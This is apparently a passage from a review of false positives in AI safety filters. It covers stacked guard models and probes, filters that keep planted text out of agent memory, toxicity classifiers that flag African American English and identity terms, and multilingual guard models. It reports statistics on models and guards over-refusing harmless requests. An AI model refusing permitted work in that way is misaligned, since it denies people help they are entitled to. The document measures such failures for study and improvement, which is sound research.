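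The undefended refusal rate can also change with the type of input. When Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture to the same harmless prompts, with no defence running, refusals rose from 3% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20% to 79% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a deployer measured the baseline on plain text but many users attach files, the deployer would attribute the model's own refusals to the guard.

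### Risky-looking prompts and ordinary ones

The 83% and 99.5% figures can't be taken as forecasts for a live service, because both of Alotaibi and Ahmed's sets consist of prompts chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones, and both target models are small and old. The second model, Llama-2-7B, refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench sample with no safeguards. With all seven safeguards it refused all 500 prompts, so that result can't show how the layers combine.

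The choice of harmless prompts can matter more than the choice of filter. Zhang and colleagues ran WildGuard, an open guard model, on 100 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and 100 more ordinary prompts from the same benchmark. It blocked 78 of the hard prompts and 13 of the ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 10 and 1, respectively. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of 805 everyday instructions and 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, also far below the rates for whole stacks.

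The block rate on one kind of prompt is also a poor guide to the rate on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their probes to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, the middle-layer probe blocked 15% of the OR-Bench sample and 26% of the matched prompts.

Testing monitors in pairs is more useful for ordinary traffic. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, slightly under half of them in English. Four were guard models, two were probes, and the last, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

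Under the any-flag rule, the 21 possible pairs of the seven monitors flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of the messages, compared with the 1.99% that independence predicts. The product formula therefore slightly overestimated the flag rate on ordinary chats, as expected when layers overlap and none of them rewrites the prompt. The correlation between false positives, calculated with the two-layer formula, is about 0.1 for the least similar pairs, about 0.5 for the most similar, and typically near 0.2. These figures are rough because the published rates are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point.

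Similar designs tended to share false positives. Each pair of monitors that read activations flagged 1.6% of harmless messages, and the guard models WildGuard and Qwen3Guard together flagged 1.5%. The pairs with the highest rate, 1.9%, combined Latent Guard with a guard model that reads text. A deployer who picks layers for their variety should therefore expect more false positives, though at these settings the best and worst pairs differed by only four messages in a thousand.

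The pair that missed the least harm flagged 1.8% of the harmless messages, nearly twice the rate of a single monitor. To make the comparison fair, Karne then tightened both thresholds until each pair flagged at most 1%. When either monitor could flag a message, no pair within that limit missed less harm than the best single monitor. This fits Alotaibi and Ahmed's finding that stacks stop less harm than separate tests suggest. Averaging the two monitors' scores instead let one of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor. Karne combined monitors that different teams had built separately, so layers designed to work together, like Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier, may do better.

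Changing the users raised the false-positive rate more than adding a second monitor did. Karne applied the same thresholds to harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. All seven monitors, set to a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of these messages, whereas adding a second monitor had never quite doubled the rate. To get back to 1% on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the thresholds had to be so strict that they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat.

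A guard's false-positive rate can stay low on ordinary chats while rising sharply on other harmless requests. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary ones, then reset its threshold to flag 1% of WildChat. On a separate sample of ordinary chats, it flagged 0.6%, down from 1.4% before the training, so a team that monitored only this rate would have seen an improvement. But on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions containing alarming words (asking how to kill a Python process, for example), its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 13.7%. After the same training, Llama Guard 3's rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 37.3%. Karne attributes these increases to the harmless training examples, which contained no such words, so the guard learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of harm. When the training included harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty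 for shifting the scores of harmless text, Qwen3Guard's rate on XSTest was 4.8%.

### Filters on an agent's memory

Many agents store notes from earlier conversations and retrieve them later, which gives a stack more text to filter. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four filters meant to keep planted text out of these notes. All the conversations were harmless, so every flag was a false positive. Three filters checked each turn of the conversation before the agent stored anything: a list of suspicious phrases, a check on where the text came from, and a language model that looked for anomalies. The fourth, a reranker, used a language model to judge each stored note when the agent retrieved it.

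The phrase list and the source check never fired. The source check's result is uninformative, because the conversations had no record of their source and the test treated every turn as the user's own. The anomaly check blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), which were the same three turns in each of three runs. The reranker dropped 169 of the 7,650 memories it evaluated (2.2%).

That 2.2% understates how often the reranker affected the user. The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. If the drops had been independent, about 20% would have. The share was lower because the drops clustered. The reranker judged a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, and it dropped the average rejected memory 2.4 times. A person whose notes look suspicious would lose the same ones repeatedly.

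Losing these memories had little measurable effect on the agent's accuracy. With the reranker on, the share of correct answers rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8). Bhowmik and an outside annotator reviewed 50 of the drops and found that the memory's content justified only 2. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question, but only 3 of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The agent often had enough other material to answer from. This won't be true of every agent or filter. In AgentDojo, an earlier test Bhowmik cites, a detector's false positives cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69% to 41.5%.

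With all four filters stacked, the anomaly check blocked the same three turns per run and the reranker dropped 1.3% of memories, fewer than when it ran alone. Blocking a turn changes what the agent stores afterwards, so the reranker was filtering a different set of memories, and Bhowmik doesn't claim that stacking made it more lenient. Only the extra token use clearly added up, at 1.5% for the anomaly check, 3.0% for the reranker and 4.5% for the stack. The filters at the storing stage fired too rarely for the experiment to show whether false positives would compound in a busier system.

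Anyone planning a similar test can learn from two mishaps in Bhowmik's study. When Bhowmik first wrapped the filters around one another, the reranker lost access to the memory store and crashed on every question. The crashes were easy to notice, but a filter that failed silently could have been mistaken for one with no false positives. An earlier version of the study also reported that the reranker cut accuracy by 4.4 points, but about two-thirds of that loss came from running the agent on a different model in the filtered condition than in the baseline.

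## Dialect, identity terms and reclaimed words

Karne's retrained guard model flagged harmless questions because it had learned to treat alarming words as signs of harm. Toxicity classifiers, which score how rude or abusive a text is, can learn to treat words that name groups of people, and the ordinary vocabulary of a dialect, in the same way. The resulting false positives affect people who write about their own identity or in their own dialect. Most of the evidence concerns toxicity classifiers, which online platforms were using well before guard models existed.

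### How the name of a group raises a score

An early classifier from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the classifier's training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

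Raters called 9.6% of the comments in a test sample toxic. With that figure, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing a word that are toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{word}) = \frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{word})}$$

For "gay" this is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58%. The last column below gives the results for other words. These percentages are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

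| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Most comments containing "gay" in the training data were toxic, so a classifier using that word alone would predict toxicity. Classifiers also use the other words in a comment, but "I am a gay man" has few of them, and the training data had too few harmless examples for a classifier to learn the difference. Short comments were also more often toxic, so a short, harmless sentence about being gay resembled the toxic ones in two ways. A classifier could learn this error even if no rater was prejudiced and every label was correct, because the error comes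 from the mix of comments in the sample.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into sentence templates to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic and half harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything"). They then compared the false-positive rate for each term with the overall rate.

That comparison depends on the threshold, and measures that avoid thresholds can mislead in another way. In a made-up example from the same paper, a classifier gives every comment containing "short" a higher toxicity score, whether or not the comment is harmless. Many harmless "short" comments therefore outrank toxic comments about other people, and the ranking quality on the combined data is only 0.79. Measured separately for comments containing "tall", "average" and "short", the ranking quality is 0.93 each time, so the separate results don't reveal the problem.

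*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) splits ranking quality into three numbers to expose such shifts. The first measures ranking quality only among comments that mention the group. The second compares harmless comments about the group with harmful comments about anything else, and a low value means that the group will get false positives at many thresholds. The third compares harmful comments about the group with harmless comments about anything else, and a low value suggests that the filter will miss harmful comments about the group. The team also released nearly two million labelled comments, 450,000 of them annotated for the identities they mention, so that developers could test on real comments as well as templates. Even when all three numbers are perfect, a badly placed threshold could flag more of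 the group's harmless comments if their scores have the same average as those of other harmless comments but spread more widely.

### How a dialect raises a score

Labels for text written in dialect can be wrong. People building hate-speech datasets often search for tweets containing words from a list of abusive terms, then pay crowdworkers to label them. The workers see the text but nothing about its author. If they don't know African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, they may mistake a casual expression for an insult. A classifier trained on these labels then learns to use features of AAE to predict the label "offensive".

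In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets. The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, the variety associated with mostly white neighbourhoods. That is a group gap (the difference between two groups' false-positive rates) of 37 percentage points and a group ratio (one rate divided by the other) of about five. The second classifier's false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for White-aligned English.

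The classifiers also wrongly passed White-aligned tweets at a higher rate than AAE tweets. The first classifier passed 7.9% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, and 1.1% of the AAE tweets with those labels.

The 46.3% is not a forecast for a live platform, because the first collection started from a list of hate-speech terms. In that collection, 77% of tweets are labelled "offensive", so even the harmless ones are unusual. The denominator also includes some tweets labelled hate speech, a harsher label than "offensive". On a much broader collection of 56 million tweets, the same classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for White-aligned English, a ratio of about two. Nobody had labelled those tweets, so reading the difference as bias means assuming that AAE tweets are no more offensive on average, an assumption Sap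 and colleagues state.

Their other experiment gives better evidence that annotators cause some of the problem. Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets in three conditions, with five judgements per tweet in each. One set of workers saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said 42.5% of AAE tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% for workers told the likely dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. The tweets were the same, so the extra information must have changed the judgements. However, some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about 75% of all the workers were white, so the experiment can't show which set of labels AAE speakers would endorse.

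Annotators' beliefs, as well as their knowledge, affect how they label text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a 2022 study in which Sap and other researchers compared annotators' ratings with their attitudes. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on a dataset labelled mainly by such annotators would learn to make both errors.

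Careful instructions don't seem to be enough. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets and ran it on tweets from users whose language was mostly Black-aligned or mostly White-aligned. The datasets had very different annotators:

| Who labelled the training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
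|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's authors, with an outside check for bias | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers told to judge context, not single words | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| The dataset's authors | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The crowdworkers told to ignore individual words produced the dataset with the largest ratio, and the activists' dataset was no better than average. This suggests that the choice of tweets to label matters too. If the harmful examples come from a search for terms that AAE speakers also use casually, a classifier will associate those terms with harm regardless of who labels the tweets.

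Differences in vocabulary between the two groups explain some of the ratio. One reclaimed form of a racial slur, for example, appeared in about 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the White-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained a given word, most of the disparities persisted but shrank, and a few reversed. The difference in vocabulary doesn't excuse the filter, because a person who often uses a word harmlessly will still have more harmless messages flagged.

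The more serious weakness is that software decides which tweets are in AAE. Sap and Davidson relied on the same program, which learned the vocabulary of different neighbourhoods by matching the locations of tweets with US census data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied this program to web pages and asked native AAE speakers to check the results. The speakers found features of AAE in only 44.7% of the texts to which the program gave a probability of 50–60%, and in just 23.0% of those to which it gave at least 90%. Many of the rejected texts were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The program may well do better on tweets, which it was built for, but its confidence score is a poor guide to dialect on web pages.

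In one check that avoids this problem, Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on tweets from 374 African American and 3,184 white survey participants who had stated their own race. The first classifier put the probability of "offensive" at 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white ones, a ratio of 1.5 instead of two. The effect is therefore not just an artefact of the dialect software, and a smaller ratio is to be expected because many African Americans tweet in AAE only some of the time or not at all.

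### Words whose meaning depends on the speaker

Communities sometimes reclaim a slur and use it with pride or affection. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite by Röttger and other researchers, pairs such uses with hateful ones. One harmless case reads "We fought hard for queer rights," and its hateful partner uses the same word as an insult. According to Sabadin and colleagues, all four models in the original test classified most of the harmless reclaimed-slur cases as hateful, with accuracy ranging from roughly 18% to 40%. The two commercial services were the least accurate.

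Yet the same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Harmless sentences like "That's a great fucking idea" are much more common in the training data than affectionate uses of a slur. A general test of profanity would therefore have missed the models' errors on reclaimed slurs.

Also in 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran prominent American drag queens' tweets through Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and the others attribute the drag queens' scores to "mock impoliteness", in which friends trade insults to show closeness and to practise coping with real hostility. White nationalists can write in polite, even academic prose, so a filter that relies on rude vocabulary detects little in it.

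Better training can't fully solve this for a filter that reads only the text. If an insider and an outsider send exactly the same words, the filter must score both messages the same, although one may be friendly and the other abusive. Platforms could give the filter the surrounding conversation, or information about who is speaking to whom. A chatbot usually has less of this context, unless users describe themselves.

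In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models 2,219 unfinished Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics, and asked for a short reply. Some versions introduced the user as a Black, Singaporean or white man who worked in sales. In others, the request itself was in African American English or Singaporean English. Stating a Black identity increased refusals, whereas asking in dialect reduced them to nearly zero.

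The first result fits what happened with "I am a gay man". In both cases, naming a group seems to make a cautious model more cautious. The second result contradicts the claim that AI systems always penalise dialect. But the AAE condition used a single opening ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and the sentence to complete stayed in standard English. The researchers wrote that opening with help from a language model. The result therefore shows only how two models reacted to one informal request, repeated thousands of times. Even so, it suggests that a bias in toxicity classifiers may not appear in the answering model's refusals.

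### Five commercial moderation services

Many platforms buy their filters instead of training them. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four public datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. The table gives false-positive rates on two of the datasets, followed by the causes the researchers identified for a sample of false positives.

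| | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 7.2% | 5.6% | 39.1% | 16.4% | 1.2% |
| False-positive rate, Civil Comments (long reader comments) | 7.5% | 17.1% | 58.4% | 20.4% | 3.3% |
| *Share of sampled false positives:* | | | | | |
| Neutral sentence with an identity term | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
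| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Reply to hate speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed word | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |

Rates for some groups were again far worse than the average. On ToxiGen, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

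A high rate for one group could mean that the dataset contains harder sentences about that group. To rule this out, the researchers changed only the identity terms in each sentence and compared the scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and every sample. The word "gay" added 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" added 0.05. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score compared with "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least sensitive to these swaps.

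The mechanism that Dixon and colleagues described in 2017 still appears in newer data. In HateXplain, another of the four datasets, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral identity terms were labeled hate speech. A filter trained on this dataset without correction would learn to associate those terms with hate speech.

In the lower half of the table, dialect accounts for only 1% to 7% of the sampled false positives. These figures are shares of errors and don't measure the risk to an individual AAE speaker. If a dataset contains little AAE, dialect can't cause many of its errors, even if the filter flags every AAE sentence in it. Google's 0% for reclaimed words doesn't show that it handles them well either, because the service flagged so much ordinary text that other categories dominated the sample. Assigning errors to categories also took judgement, and after two practice rounds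 the two coders reached substantial but imperfect agreement (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the service, they thought the supposedly harmless text was hateful.

Perspective had low false positive rates, but it also missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Those sentences often express contempt without any slur, so a filter that relies on strong words misses them. Sabadin and colleagues argue that false positives on harmless dialect and misses on polite abuse both happen because the filter responds to vocabulary instead of what the message does. The results here fit that argument, although studies have rarely measured both errors in the same community.

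### What tests of newer filters have found

Few researchers have tested current guard models on English dialects. The available studies cover an older toxicity classifier and the filters around image generators, and neither is a good substitute for testing a model such as Llama Guard on text by speakers of African American English (AAE).

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the others. Ghimire reports the ratio as 1.8, though it is closer to 1.9. On the "identity hate" label, the AAE tweets scored almost nine times as high on average.

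Most of the AAE tweets scored low, with a median of about 0.05, but a minority scored very high and raised the average. A filter would flag only that minority, so the average score is not a false-positive rate. At every threshold between the extremes, the classifier flagged more AAE than standard tweets. Ghimire calls these flags false positives by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which can't be quite right. The dialect labels also come from the same program that Sap and Davidson used, and the two samples differ in topic. The study therefore shows that one popular model still flags AAE tweets more often, but not how much of the difference is error.

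Translating the same text into several dialects controls for topic. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image requests in five varieties of English. They then ran three text filters on the results: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. LatentGuard is a different tool from the Latent Guard in Karne's tests.

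| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.09% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.25% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.17% |

These false-positive rates vary by dialect, and the pattern differs between filters. Compared with standard English, NSFW-T flagged Chicano English nearly three times as often and Jamaican English only half as often. LatentGuard showed almost the reverse pattern for those two dialects. A deployer therefore can't test a filter on one dialect and infer how often it will wrongly flag another.

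OpenAI's service flagged only two to six of the 2,400 prompts in each variety, too few to reveal a gap between varieties unless it was very large. The service was set so leniently for this task that it caught 30% of a separate set of toxic prompts in standard English and 25% in Jamaican English. AAE and Jamaican English speakers thus got no extra false positives but somewhat less protection.

Kim and colleagues tested whether these filters simply react to unfamiliar text. They added typing errors to the standard prompts until their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) had shifted as far as those of the dialect versions. The errors changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, so it must have been responding to something specific about the dialects. Typing errors alone raised LatentGuard's rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, about as much as the dialects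 did or more. On harmless prompts, it seems to react mainly to unusual spelling and wording. An AAE speaker is flagged twice as often in either case, but the two causes would need different remedies.

The translations are open to doubt because no native speaker wrote or checked them. One describes a boy on a skateboard "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", where the original had only a "dynamic jump trick". NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92, and the added slang may have contributed. The Chicano English versions are the most doubtful, because their embeddings had an average similarity of 0.61 to the originals, barely above the 0.56 between two unrelated prompts in the same category. Kim and colleagues translated everything back into standard English and found negligible changes in toxicity and meaning, which is reassuring. Still, the 43.8% is a sign of a problem, but it doesn't reliably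 measure what Chicano English speakers would experience.

Layers that change the input can also treat dialects differently. PromptGuard adds a learned safety prompt to the user's request and never refuses. With it, the image matched the request much less closely for about 20% of the harmless standard prompts. For the dialect prompts, that share was between 40% and 50%, even in Indian English, which the text filters hardly penalised. The measure is coarse, because a change of style can look like censorship. Still, as with SAGE, a log of blocked requests would not show the problem.

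### Training data and reward models

Some of the unequal treatment starts in the training text. Deas and colleagues searched 12 public collections of it for African American English and found the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in the general-purpose collections. In one collection restricted to educational text, the share was 0.0009%.

Filtering accounts for part of this scarcity. C4, a large collection of web pages, exists in versions with and without a block list of offensive words. The block list cut the collection from 395 million to 365 million documents, a loss of about 8%. It cut the documents that software classed as AAE from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. The software wrongly counts many pages as AAE, and song lyrics with strong language probably make up some of the loss, so the true figure for everyday AAE could be quite different. But most of the 16 quality, language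 and toxicity filters that Deas and colleagues tested were also more likely to keep White-aligned text than AAE.

The African American English (AAE) text that remains after filtering isn't always representative of the dialect. It includes rap lyrics and posts from corporate social media accounts, and native speakers judged more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 potentially inappropriate for a language model to produce. A model that learns AAE mainly from such text might associate the dialect with aggression, though the study did not test this.

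Developers then train the answering model with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. The scores also shape what the answering model learns to refuse, so a reward model that misreads a dialect could affect that layer of the stack. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples, each with a prompt, a good answer and a bad one. When software had converted all the text into AAE, the models picked the good answer less often, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

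Training with a less accurate reward model can produce unsafe answers as well as false refusals. When a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model correctly gave the higher score to the answer that declined. When the prompt and both answers were in African American English, it gave the higher score to the answer that revealed the PIN.

All 17 reward models scored machine-converted AAE lower than the standard version, often by a wide margin. With pairs based on text that people had written in AAE, only six models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. AAE speakers had rated the conversion software's output as only moderately natural (3 out of 5), so awkward writing may partly explain its lower scores. However, the human-written texts were scored without a prompt, which is an unusual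 way to use a reward model. The loss of accuracy is the more reliable result, but it also comes from converted text.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that synthetic text may also understate the effects of real AAE. Its own corpus starts with 17,479 tweets from accounts that software had linked to AAE speakers. Given the beginning of an AAE tweet, all six language models tested tended to prefer a continuation in standard English. The preference was strongest for negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". The study tested how models continue text, not how they moderate it, but it shows that they tend to correct ordinary AAE grammar.

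### What debiasing has achieved

To reduce false positives on identity terms, Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples of the terms to the training data. They chose 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles so that each term had the normal balance of toxic and harmless examples at each text length. The additions increased the training data by less than 4%. Differences between terms in the false-positive rate shrank by 29%, and differences in the miss rate shrank as well. Ranking quality on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages slightly widened the false-positive differences, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

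Adding encyclopedia text left about 70% of the original variation, and the method works only for terms that someone thinks to list. It may still have had a lasting effect. In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's Perspective had the lowest false-positive rates on both datasets in the table and the smallest share of errors on neutral sentences with identity terms. But slurs in non-hateful contexts made up 23% of its sampled false positives, the highest share of the five services. Encyclopedia text does little to reduce false positives on reclaimed words, because encyclopedias rarely use them affectionately.

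Sap and colleagues showed that telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect changes their labels. They didn't train a new classifier on those labels, so it is unknown how much this would reduce a filter's false positives. The dialect information also came from software, so its mistakes would reach the annotators.

Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement from retraining. When they trained a small classifier only on standard English, its false-positive rates for the five dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. With 0.5% dialect text in the training set, the average gap was 5.2 points, and with 1%, or about 40 of roughly 4,150 prompts, it was only 0.1. At the 0.5% level, drawing dialect examples more often during training reduced the gap from 5.2 points to 3.0. A more complicated method, which trains on whichever group is doing worst, added almost nothing.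 Results at this level varied so much between training runs that even the improvement to 3.0 is uncertain.

Forty examples probably won't solve the problem in practice. GPT-5.4 produced both the training and the test dialect, so the classifier only had to learn one model's imitation of how people speak. Its accuracy on the balanced data was almost 100%, which suggests that these harmful and harmless prompts were unusually easy to tell apart. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that including a few dialect examples in the training data is much better than including none, and that finding a few is feasible.

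*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* presents a method that changes a model's activations while it runs, by adding a direction that separates AAE from standard English. This increased the models' tendency to continue AAE text in AAE about twice as much as the best alternative did, with little loss of fluency in standard English. Its effect on refusals and flags is untested. The paper notes that older remedies have drawbacks, since training on more dialect text can reduce accuracy on standard English, and translating a user's message before the model reads it erases the dialect.

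Raising the threshold is the easiest change, and it would spare some harmless AAE messages. But in Ghimire's test the gap persisted across the whole range of useful thresholds. A higher threshold would also let through more abuse, some of it aimed at the AAE speakers the change was supposed to help.

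## Languages other than English

Most of the training text for safety filters is in English. Filters learn from far less text in most other languages, which leads to both false positives and missed abuse aimed at speakers of those languages. Tests of guard models and other separate filters have produced rather different results from tests of the chat model's own refusals, so the two are best considered separately.

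### How a filter comes to treat languages differently

Researchers call a language low-resource if little text in it is available for training. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili in one large web collection but 5 megabytes of Wolof, which has about five million speakers. A filter trained only on English doesn't work well in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a family of small open guard models, reports early tests in which harmful requests went undetected far more often in translation than in English.

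Developers usually fill the gap by machine-translating English examples, and their choice of what to translate can create a new error. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only the harmful examples, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The cause is the same as for "I am a gay man", except that the false signal was a whole writing system rather than a single word. The developers then translated each harmful request together with a harmless one on the same topic, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

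Translation caused other problems. Models often refuse to translate harmful text, and HaloGuard's developers typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful examples per language this way, with higher losses in low-resource languages. A check for English refusal phrases missed one refusal written in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless example. More than 27% of one model's Yoruba output collapsed into repetition. The developers also had a language model check whether each harmful request was still harmful after translation, but in a trial it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate. They switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which are among the languages with the least data.

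Translated text also tends to be tidier than what people type. Models turn slang and fragments into formal sentences unless instructed not to, and a filter trained on those sentences learns little about everyday messages. HaloGuard's developers gave instructions to preserve the original tone. But they also required Hindi to be written in Devanagari script, not in the Latin letters many people use for informal Hindi online.

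A multilingual filter may give higher scores in one language than in another. Sabadin and colleagues tested a multilingual toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless but difficult text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it flagged 42% of the harmless texts in French and 58% in Portuguese, and missed 54% of the hateful texts in French and 25% in Portuguese. The shared threshold thus gave Portuguese speakers more false positives and French speakers more misses. Setting a separate threshold for each language could even out the errors but not remove them, because the classifier's ranking quality was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, barely better than guessing.

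### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues compared that classifier with four other open systems: a list of offensive words, two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained for 17 languages. They took the test cases from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, in which native speakers wrote or checked the examples.

The harmless cases look like hate speech. Some mention a group neutrally, some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and others negate a hateful remark or contain friendly swearing. The hateful cases contain no slurs, swearing or open insults. Each cell in the table lists the percentage of harmless cases flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful cases missed.

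| System | English | Portuguese | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 29.0 / 75.4 | 4.3 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 / 15.0 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2 / 8.6 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 63.6 / 3.6 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

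The word list flagged more harmless text in English, where it has the most matching words, than in any other language. It caught nothing in Arabic. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it couldn't match Hindi written in Latin letters.

On these cases, all three guard models missed much more hate in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in English, so they protected speakers of those languages much less. Their false-positive rates were high across languages and varied far less. For the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, the differences in this rate between languages were no larger than chance would produce, and the same was true of the small Qwen3Guard once Hindi was left out. Comparing the best and worst of many languages exaggerates the gap, so the comparison needs a statistical correction.

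These rates don't predict error rates in ordinary conversation, because the harmless cases are difficult by design. In French, even the native-speaking annotators called 55% of them hateful. The guard models were also built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot. An insult that asks for nothing isn't a harmful request, which is why HaloGuard's developers left a toxicity test out of their evaluation. This difference in task could explain some of the missed hate, but not why the large Qwen3Guard missed 9% in English and 77% in romanised Hindi.

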